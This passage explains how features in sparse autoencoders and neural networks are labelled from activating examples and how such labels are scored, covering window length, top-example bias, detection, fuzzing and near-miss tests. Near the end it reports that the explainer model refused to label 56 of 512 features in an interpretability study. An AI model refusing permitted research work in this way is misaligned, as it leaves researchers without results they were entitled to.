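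| OpenAI | 3.84 million | 5 | 64 | 320 |
| Choi and colleagues | over 3 billion | 10–20 | 65 | 650–1,300 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 40 | 32 | 1,280 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | about 500,000 | up to 30 | up to 33 | up to 990 |

A short window can cut off the text that made the feature fire. Paulo and colleagues ran the subject model on stretches of 256 tokens but gave the explainer only 32. If the feature fires on the fifth token in the window, the explainer gets only four of the tokens before it, while more than 200 earlier ones may have affected the activation.

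A latent might fire on "she" only in witness statements. If the words "witness" and "court" appear 100 tokens earlier, outside the excerpts the explainer is given, all 40 examples will look like ordinary uses of "she". The explainer will probably write "the pronoun she", a label with perfect recall and very low precision.

Paulo and colleagues expected to miss features like this and left them for future work. Longer windows would require either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer. Changing the window length made little difference to scores in their tests, so most features probably have fairly short triggers. But a median score can stay the same while a minority of features get much worse labels.

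*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes better use of a short window by ending it at the target token, so that every other token in it could have affected the activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses contexts of 1,024 tokens. It studies an SAE whose features operate on different timescales, and finds that the fast features respond to nearby words while the slow ones follow the broader meaning of a text. A 32-token window is most likely to misrepresent the slow features.

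Rare features are a separate problem because they provide few or no examples. The 15% of latents that never fired in the 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B amount to roughly 20,000. Most of them were not dead, since they fired when the text was longer or came from a different dataset. When Paulo and colleagues ran the model on stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of latents never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, even with stretches of 256 tokens, and the share that fired fewer than 200 times fell from about 30% to 15%.

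Larger SAEs seem to have a higher proportion of latents that rarely fire. In an SAE with 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues take this to mean that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

In smaller corpora, even more features have too few examples. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 320,000 tokens from each corpus for examples of 300 Pythia latents. They found at least one example for 258 latents in the Pile, but for only 215 in Wikipedia. For a larger model, Apertus-8B, requiring ten examples per feature cut the number of features they could study by 51%. An average score for a set of labels covers only the features that fired often enough to be scored.

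## Why a feature's strongest examples are not a fair sample

Features that fire often pose a different problem. They have thousands of activating examples, and somebody has to choose the few that the explainer receives. Many methods choose the strongest, which are easy to find and usually have something obvious in common. A label based on them depends on three premises:

1. The strongest examples share a property, P.
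2. The feature's weaker firings also have P.
3. The corpus covers the kinds of input to which people will apply the label.

A feature's top examples can show that its strongest firings share a property P, but they can't establish that the feature responds to P in general, because they provide no evidence about weaker firings or other corpora. If a feature fires 3,800 times in a corpus, its 40 strongest firings are about 1% of the total. If all 40 have P and nobody has checked the others, the label's recall (the share of all firings that have P) could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, even on that corpus.

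### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether top examples suggest the same meaning in different corpora. They used BERT, an older Google language model, to turn each of 624,712 sentences into a vector of 768 numbers. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels.

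The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. Among the Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear pattern, but a label based on it would have failed on the other two.

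To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus each set came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Two people judged every set.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
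| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons, so a pattern among ten top examples is poor evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own. However, these "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector. Unlike MLP neurons, they are not special axes, so there was little reason to expect them to differ from random directions. The study does not show that top examples are equally unreliable for MLP neurons or SAE latents.

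One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a simple classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Suppose the space has two dimensions, with the song questions near (3, 5) and the dated events near (3, −5). Both groups have an activation of about 3 on the direction (1, 0), the highest in their own corpus, although they are far apart and unrelated.

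Another explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble each other even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest made up 48% of the neurons' top-ten examples, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

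The last explanation is human error. The most cautious annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. This is still far more than chance would produce across four corpora, but most of the trends found in one corpus did not hold in all of them.

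### What the weaker firings have in common

A larger or more varied corpus does not help if the explainer still receives only the strongest examples from it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. A label based only on the neuron's top images, such as "skiing", would leave out the dog-like animals.

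Paulo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples affects labels for SAE latents. They sorted each latent's activating examples by strength and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They gave the explainer the top examples, random activating examples, or an equal number from each decile. They then tested every label on 100 passages that activated the latent, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not.

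The table shows median scores on three tests. In the passage test, a scorer decides which passages activate the latent. In the token test, it decides whether the highlighted words fit the label. The similarity test compares numerical representations of the label and the passages. Random labels scored 0.51 on all three.

| Examples given to the explainer | Passage test | Token test | Similarity test |
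|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The differences are small, and labels from top examples scored better on the similarity test, possibly because short, concrete labels resemble the passages more closely. But labels with similar average scores can make different kinds of error. Those from top examples were better at rejecting passages that did not activate the latent and worse at recognising those that did, especially in the lowest deciles.

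Suppose a label written from top examples matches 50 of 100 activating passages and wrongly matches 6 of 100 non-activating ones. It gets 50 + 94 = 144 out of 200 right, or 0.72. A broader label that matches 66 activating passages and 18 non-activating ones gets 66 + 82 = 148 right, or 0.74. The broader label scores higher on this test, but most passages in ordinary text do not activate a given latent, so its extra false matches would matter much more there.

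Two of Paulo and colleagues' latents show how either approach can fail. The explainer used top examples to describe one latent as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The label based on examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which suggests that the latent responds largely to the spelling. The narrow label scored 0.74 on the passage test, and the broader one scored 0.93.

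For the other latent, the explainer used the top examples to write a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. When given examples from the whole range, it missed the pattern and wrote a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

Weak activations can be confusing because some may be little more than noise, and the SAE's design affects how many there are. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that random examples are more consistent in SAEs that keep only the *k* largest activations on each token, because this design in effect sets small activations to zero. Removing weak activations from the SAE itself is safer than leaving them out of the explainer's examples, because if they are only left out of the examples, the latent still fires on those inputs and the label ignores them.

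Even a display that appears to cover the whole range can favour strong firings. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, points out that Anthropic's feature pages take examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, not from deciles. Here are some invented counts for a feature that fires 1,000 times, with two examples from each interval:

| Activation | Firings | Examples displayed |
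|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 2 | 2 |
| 6–8 | 10 | 2 |
| 4–6 | 38 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 150 | 2 |
| 0–2 | 800 | 2 |

The 50 strongest firings are 5% of the total but provide six of the ten examples. The post suggests printing each interval's share of the firings beside it, which would let readers correct for the imbalance. It also argues that naming a feature after its top examples describes it by its extreme cases.

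### Properties that occur together

Even if every input in a varied corpus that activates a feature has a certain property, the feature may respond to something else that accompanies that property. Pictures of skiers usually contain snow, mountains, bright light and people in helmets. Any of these could activate the feature, and ten pictures that contain all of them cannot show which one does.

Labelling a feature from only its strongest examples can make the label too narrow. Suppose a feature's activation is 3 on pictures with snow alone, 2 on pictures with skis alone and 5 on pictures with both. If the corpus has at least ten pictures with both, all of the top ten will contain both, and the explainer will probably write "skiing on snow". Pictures of a snowy field or a ski shop would show that this label is too narrow, but their activations are too low to reach the top ten.

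Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, studied the choice of examples for image features, using computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote labels from images in different parts of the activation range, then used each label to predict which new images would activate the feature. The scores below are F1 scores in per cent, where random guessing scores about 50.

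| Range of activating images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 90% | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Strongest 60% | 61.2 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Strongest 50% | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Strongest 20% | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Only the most extreme | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

For tissue and satellite images, the most extreme examples produced clearly worse labels than a broad selection. Meissen and colleagues think many of the extreme images are outliers. For example, a feature for hypochromasia, or unusually pale staining, might fire most strongly on an empty slide with no tissue to stain. Extreme examples are also less varied, which makes it harder to tell the essential property from others that usually appear with it. The generated faces have few such outliers, which may be why strong examples worked better there.

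Comparing two images that differ in only one property is a more direct way to separate properties. Meissen and colleagues used an image generator to create such pairs. For faces, this raised the score from 65.9 with randomly chosen non-activating images to 67.2, probably because it is easy to imagine the same face without glasses. It lowered the score from 68.4 to 60.5 for tissue and from 69.6 to 65.2 for satellite images. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

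Similar real images worked less well as the contrast than random ones in all three collections, which suggests that real images differing in a single property are rare. A label can also score well despite some of the mistakes these comparisons should prevent. If two properties nearly always occur together in the new images too, a label that names the wrong one will still predict activations accurately.

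### Testing image labels on the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing labels describe image neurons when weak activations are included. It measures the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the labelled concept across 50,000 images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the label predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

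Paying people to check every image would cost about $600 per label, mostly spent on images without the concept. The researchers instead used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images would be most informative, and chose those more often. To keep the estimate fair, they gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen, so an image with 50 times its normal chance of selection counts for one-fiftieth as much.

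Errors by the raters were another problem, since they were wrong about 23% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rater per image would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. The researchers therefore collected three ratings per image and calculated the probability that the concept was really there. If they assume beforehand that 5% of images contain the concept, three votes in favour give

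(0.05 × 0.77³) / (0.05 × 0.77³ + 0.95 × 0.23³) ≈ 66%

With two votes in favour and one against, the probability is only 15%, even though a majority vote would count the concept as present.

These techniques cut the estimated cost of the study from about $90,000 to $2,160. It covered 1,000 labels, from five labelling methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models. The best method, Linear Explanations, was also the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Its average correlation was about 0.2, which squares to 0.04, so a typical label accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in a neuron's activations. Two newer methods built on language models, MAIA and DnD, did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which leads to overly specific labels.

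This is weaker evidence about sampling than Paulo and colleagues' experiment, because the five methods differ in many ways besides sampling. SigLIP also helped produce the winning labels and supplied the starting probabilities for scoring, which may have favoured those labels. With neutral starting probabilities, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant. The correlations are low partly because many of the neurons are polysemantic. The 2025 preprint of *Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on language models might do better on SAE latents, which top examples may describe more adequately.

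### Do strong activations matter most?

One defence of top examples is that strong activations affect the model's output most, so a label that describes them covers what matters. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested this on ResNet-50. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero, measured the change in the model's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images, and added up the sizes of these changes to get the neuron's total impact.

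| Images with the strongest activations | Average share of total impact | Impact relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77% | 1.5 times |

A neuron has a much larger effect on the images that activate it most strongly than on an average image, but there are so few of these top images that they account for very little of its total impact. MILAN, an early labelling method for image models, uses 15 top images per neuron, which account for about 0.25% of the neuron's total impact. Strong activations matter more in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 39% of a neuron's impact in the last group of layers, compared with 12% in the first layer.

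These figures do not carry over directly to SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs and have no effect there. Some language-model neurons also seem to have more concentrated effects than ResNet-50's. Those that Tigges and colleagues studied, for example, matter mostly when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That supports the defence but does not justify relying on a handful of top examples. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, 300,000 are above the 97th percentile, and the 40 strongest could easily be unrepresentative of those too.

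The defence also covers only where a feature has its largest effects, but people who read labels often want to know what it means that a feature fired on a particular input. Most firings are not close to the maximum, so these readers need a label that holds for ordinary ones. If neuron 136 in ResNet-50 has a moderate activation on a photograph, the label "skiing" will mislead them, however accurate it is for the top images.

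One solution is to state the range of activations that a label covers, such as "Arabic script, at activations above 5" for the latent that Bricken and colleagues studied. This narrower claim is much safer, but it leaves activations below 5 without a label.

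## How labels are scored

A label that claims to cover only activations above 5 can still be wrong within that range. Researchers test the label by comparing a scorer's predictions with the feature's recorded activations on text the explainer did not receive. The meaning of the score depends on what the scorer has to predict and which passages it receives.

### Simulation

In simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced with its GPT-2 XL labels, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

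r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are the averages over all the tokens. Suppose the sentence "The old ferry left port" has true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Using the label "ferries", the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have an average of 2, so the deviations are (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). Their products add up to 60 and their squares to 48 and 80, which gives r = 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97.

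With the broader label "boats and harbours", the scorer might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The prediction for "port" is five times too high, but the score is still 60/√(48 × 120) = 0.79. If the passage also contained five unrelated tokens, with true and predicted activations of zero, the score would rise to 0.83 even though the label is no better. The correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 would score 0.97 as well.

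The choice of passages can hide all of a broad label's mistakes. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the passages that activate it may contain no other uses of "stop". The label "the word stop" then leads to the same predictions as the correct label, so it gets the same score. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased towards recall. Researchers usually address this by mixing top examples with random passages. Paulo and colleagues point out that the mix still gives strong activations too much weight, which researchers accept because it makes scores from a small number of passages less noisy.

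OpenAI reported in 2023 that the vast majority of labels in the first large set, which covered neurons in GPT-2 XL, scored poorly on this test. It took a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the label accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Only about 0.3% of the neurons, or roughly a thousand, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, and the method worked less well on larger subject models. These results mainly describe the neurons of a 2019 model and an explainer from 2023, so they are a poor guide to what current methods can achieve.

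### Detection

An SAE latent is zero on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. In their detection test, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order and decides which passages activate the latent.

The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

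If the scorer correctly classifies 9 of 10 activating passages and 7 of 10 non-activating ones, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.80. Guessing gives about 0.5. Averaging the two rates matters when the groups differ in size. In its 2024 tests, EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per feature. A scorer that accepted every passage would have classified about 71% of them correctly, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.5.

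The first share estimates the label's recall. Precision differs from the second share because it also depends on how rare the feature is. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 1,000, and the scorer in the example above reads 100,000 passages. It would accept 90 of the 100 that activate the latent and 29,970 of the 99,900 that do not. Only 0.3% of the accepted passages would activate the latent, even though the balanced accuracy is 0.80.

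The average can also hide which kind of mistake a label leads to. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports both shares for two sets of labels:

| Text used to write the labels | Activating passages accepted | Non-activating passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples from a corpus | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Text generated to match the feature's direction | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |

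The second set is slightly better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature and far worse at recognising those that do. These labels are probably too narrow, which the balanced accuracy alone would not show.

Detection does not test whether a label identifies the right token. If a latent fires on "ferry" and most passages containing that word are about transport, the label "news about public transport" could score well.

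### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests the tokens more directly. The scorer receives activating passages with some tokens marked and decides whether all the marked tokens fit the label. Some passages have marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and others have marks on random tokens that did not. For example, "The old **ferry** left **port**" is correctly marked and "The **old** ferry **left** port" is not. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 70 passages per feature, seven from each tenth of the activation range, with five of each seven marked correctly and two incorrectly. The score is again the balanced accuracy.

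A label can do well on fuzzing by naming the right kind of word, even if it gives no useful information about the context. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento...". Its label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where "is" was marked, but only 0.43 on detection. Verbs like this occur in most English passages, so the label is little help in deciding which passages activate the latent.

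Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, suggest that the opposite pattern, a low fuzzing score and a high detection score, means the explainer described the general context but missed a pattern in the tokens.

Random marks can also make fuzzing too easy. Another of Paulo and colleagues' labels, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulation scorer had to predict which parts of each address activated the latent. Fuzzing was still hard for Llama 3 70B, which almost completely failed to recognise incorrectly marked passages in EleutherAI's early tests.

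### Surprisal, embedding similarity and purity

Some scoring methods rank passages instead of sorting them into two groups. A common measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. If two activating passages have values of 3 and 1, and two non-activating ones have values of 2 and 0, there are four ways to pair one of each. The activating passage has the higher value in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

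Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text itself. The value of a passage *x* is

log p(x | label) − log p(x | dummy label)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the passage, and the dummy label is always "Various unrelated sentences". A label that doubles the probability of a passage gives it a value of ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is the AUROC of these values. One likely weakness is that every token in the passage counts. A label that names a topic can make many of the words more predictable, while an accurate label for a latent that fires on one comma would hardly change the total. Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal had the weakest agreement with simulation and think their version could be improved.

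Embedding scoring uses a model that turns text into vectors. Each passage's value is the cosine similarity between its vector and the label's vector (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths), and the score is again the AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not score significantly better.

Embedding similarity suits labels about topics better than labels about particular words. One latent activates on words such as "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. The label scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding similarity, because a sentence containing "plus" does not resemble a description of conjunctions. Another label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embedding similarity and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages did mention movement,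 but the simulation scorer predicted activations on the wrong words.

Purity, which Puri and colleagues use, starts from the feature. They rank passages by activation, and a language model rates whether each one contains the labelled concept. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

pⱼ is the share of the first *j* passages in the ranking that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that appear among those *j*. The feature acts as the classifier here, so pⱼ corresponds to the label's recall and rⱼ to its precision.

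Suppose four passages have activations of 9, 7, 5 and 2, and the first and third contain the concept. The purity is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. If the second and third passages contain the concept instead, the purity is ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 0.58. Strong activations on unrelated text lower the score most, so purity is good for detecting labels that cover only one meaning of a polysemantic feature.

Purity is less good at revealing that a label is too broad. The label "belt" had high purity for a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Puri and colleagues detected the problem with a second score, clarity. A language model writes new passages from the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random text. Clarity is |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 when the activations do not distinguish the two groups and 1 when they separate them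 completely. "Belt" had low clarity because it was too vague for the model to write passages that would activate the feature. A third score, responsiveness, applies the same formula to existing passages with and without the concept.

High simulation scores do not guarantee high purity. Puri and colleagues examined the labels that Choi and colleagues wrote for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The top tenth of labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues think this is because Choi and colleagues' explainer was trained on labels selected for their simulation scores.

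### Cost and agreement with human ratings

Simulation is much more expensive than the alternatives. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
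| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring needs only about 4,000 tokens per feature and a much smaller model, so it would cost around $50. The cheaper form of simulation requires the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt. The companies behind the leading closed models did not provide these, so researchers using those models had to simulate one token at a time.

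Even detection costs about 29 times as much as writing the labels. Running detection on all 34 million latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $200,000, a strong incentive to score only a sample.

To test which scores match human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against a total of 700 passages. Raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". The table shows rank correlations, which compare only the order of the labels. The last column comes from a separate set of 800 labels.

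| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With only 81 labels, the order of the top three is uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. Embedding similarity, at roughly 0.11 to 0.50, seems to match the ratings less well than fuzzing.

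The ratings also don't capture whether a label is too broad. People judged how well a label described the passage in front of them, and none of the four options let them indicate that it would also match text on which the feature does not fire. If a feature fires only on "don't stop", someone could reasonably give the label "the word stop" the top rating on every passage. Agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a score penalises overly broad labels.

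Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. They suggest detection and fuzzing as the main tests, with embedding similarity as a quick way to separate clearly bad labels from good ones.

### Random text and near misses

Detection penalises a broad label only if some of the non-activating passages match it. Most protocols choose these passages at random. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026), for example, used ten random non-activating sentences per feature. Paulo and colleagues warn that random passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, since few are likely to contain the word.

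In the earlier example of 10,000 sentences, the feature fires on the 100 that contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and another 300 contain "stop" in other contexts. The table assumes that the scorer applies each label perfectly.

| Label | Precision | Balanced accuracy, random non-activating sentences | Balanced accuracy, non-activating sentences that all contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 25% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
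| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only 3% of the non-activating sentences contain "stop", so random text barely affects the broad label's score. In about three out of four tests with ten random sentences, none would contain the word, and the broad label would get a perfect score. The narrow label loses 0.2 whichever sentences the tester uses.

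Near misses such as "the bus stop" resemble text that activates the feature but do not activate it. Researchers need a way to find them without already knowing the correct label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this by picking passages on which the tested latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. EleutherAI had tried a similar approach in 2024 but did not fully account for features that fire together.

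For each latent, the 2026 protocol uses up to 50 activating passages, 50 random non-activating ones and up to 50 near misses. The scorer answers yes or no, and its relative confidence in "yes" provides the ranking for an AUROC. Two language models, from the Qwen and Mistral families, take turns as explainer and scorer. These are the average scores for randomly chosen latents in standard SAEs:

| Subject model | Qwen explains: random text | Qwen explains: near misses | Mistral explains: random text | Mistral explains: near misses |
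|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight models tested | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

The labels lost between 30% and 40% of their advantage over chance when near misses replaced random text. The differences between subject models also shrank. With Qwen as the explainer, labels for Gemma 2 9B scored well above those for GPT-2 on random text but no higher on near misses. Comparing models or SAEs on random text alone could therefore favour those whose labels get the general topic right but not the details.

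"Near miss" has no standard definition. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, it means a passage in which the latent has some activation, but too little to pass the SAE's firing threshold. Near misses made up half of the non-activating passages in the detection test described above. The scorer still rejected 91% of the non-activating passages when using the labels from corpus text. Scores from the two protocols are not comparable, even though both include near misses.

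### Why a label gets a low score

A low score can have causes other than a poor explainer. The feature may fire on passages with nothing in common, so no short label could score well, or the scorer may misapply a good label.

Kim and colleagues built a tool to help people tell some of these cases apart, and tested it on 16,384 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each latent has labels from three explainers, and each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The user compares these with 20 activating examples and puts the latent into one of five categories:

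| Category | What went wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | – |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The activating examples have no coherent pattern | SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept without a clear boundary | SAE |

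A classifier learns from the user's decisions and sorts the remaining latents. Incoherent splitting particularly affects near-miss tests. If two latents each fire on an arbitrary half of all mathematical terms, the label "mathematical terms" describes the examples of both. The label will fail on near misses that activate the other latent, and an explainer could not fix this by describing the concept more carefully.

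None of the categories covers mistakes by the scorer. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between explainers and between scores as a sign of reliability, but acknowledge that explainers can share biases. Their scorer for detection and fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70B, is also one of the three explainers.

Scorers vary in quality. Puri and colleagues compared the ratings of several models with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that clearly expressed the concept, and Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 21%. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B gave similar scores on those two tests, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average.

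The instructions can cause mistakes too. Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt includes a demonstration with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage about a tackle and a guard matches the label, but one about a defensive end does not. All three are football positions and none is a tight end, so the demonstration gives a scorer no consistent rule to follow.

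Swapping models can show that the explainer or scorer affects the score, but not always which one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the 100 GPT-2 latents whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. Their labels scored an average of 0.470 on random text when Qwen was the explainer and Mistral the scorer, and 0.665 when the two models swapped roles. The latents were the same, so the difference must come from the language models, but both roles changed at once. Giving the same labels to two scorers would isolate the scorer's effect.

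*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reports two checks on the scorer, Claude Sonnet 5. Rescoring the same labels on the same passages changed the average score only from 0.810 to 0.811, so random variation in the scorer's answers had little effect on it. Giving each feature another feature's label produced a score of 0.504. A score well above 0.5 would have suggested that the scorer was using clues in the test passages, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines.

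Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the explainer, refused to label 56 of the 512 features when given the generated text, so those features had no label to score. The average of 0.68 reported above excludes them. Counting them as chance results lowers it to 0.66.

### Scoring features without labels

Scoring a feature without a label is one way to separate its interpretability from the explainer's skill. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, call a latent interpretable if a person can tell its activating examples from other text, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

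Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator reads five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent with similar strength and have the activating tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates a different latent and has random tokens marked. The score is the share of trials in which the evaluator identifies the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% when the other four passages were among the latent's strongest examples. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs but were generally somewhat lower.

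Comparing this test with a label's score helps locate a failure. If evaluators find a latent's intruder 80% of the time but its label scores 0.55 on detection, the examples probably share a pattern that the explainer missed or the scorer failed to apply. If both scores are low, the latent is the more likely problem, but a weak evaluator can produce the same result. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time. High intruder scores also have limits, because the intruder usually comes from an unrelated latent and so is more like random text than a near miss. Evaluators may need only a rough idea of what the other passages have in common to find it.

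Paulo and Belrose also offer a cheaper test that uses an embedding model. It takes one more activating passage, q, and measures how much closer its vector is to those of *N* activating passages, e⁺, than to those of *N* non-activating ones, e⁻:

Δ⁺ = (1/N) × [Σ cos(q, e⁺) − Σ cos(q, e⁻)]

If the average similarity is 0.7 to the activating passages and 0.4 to the others, Δ⁺ is 0.3. The test repeats the calculation for a non-activating passage, with the two groups reversed, and computes an AUROC from the results over many sets of passages.

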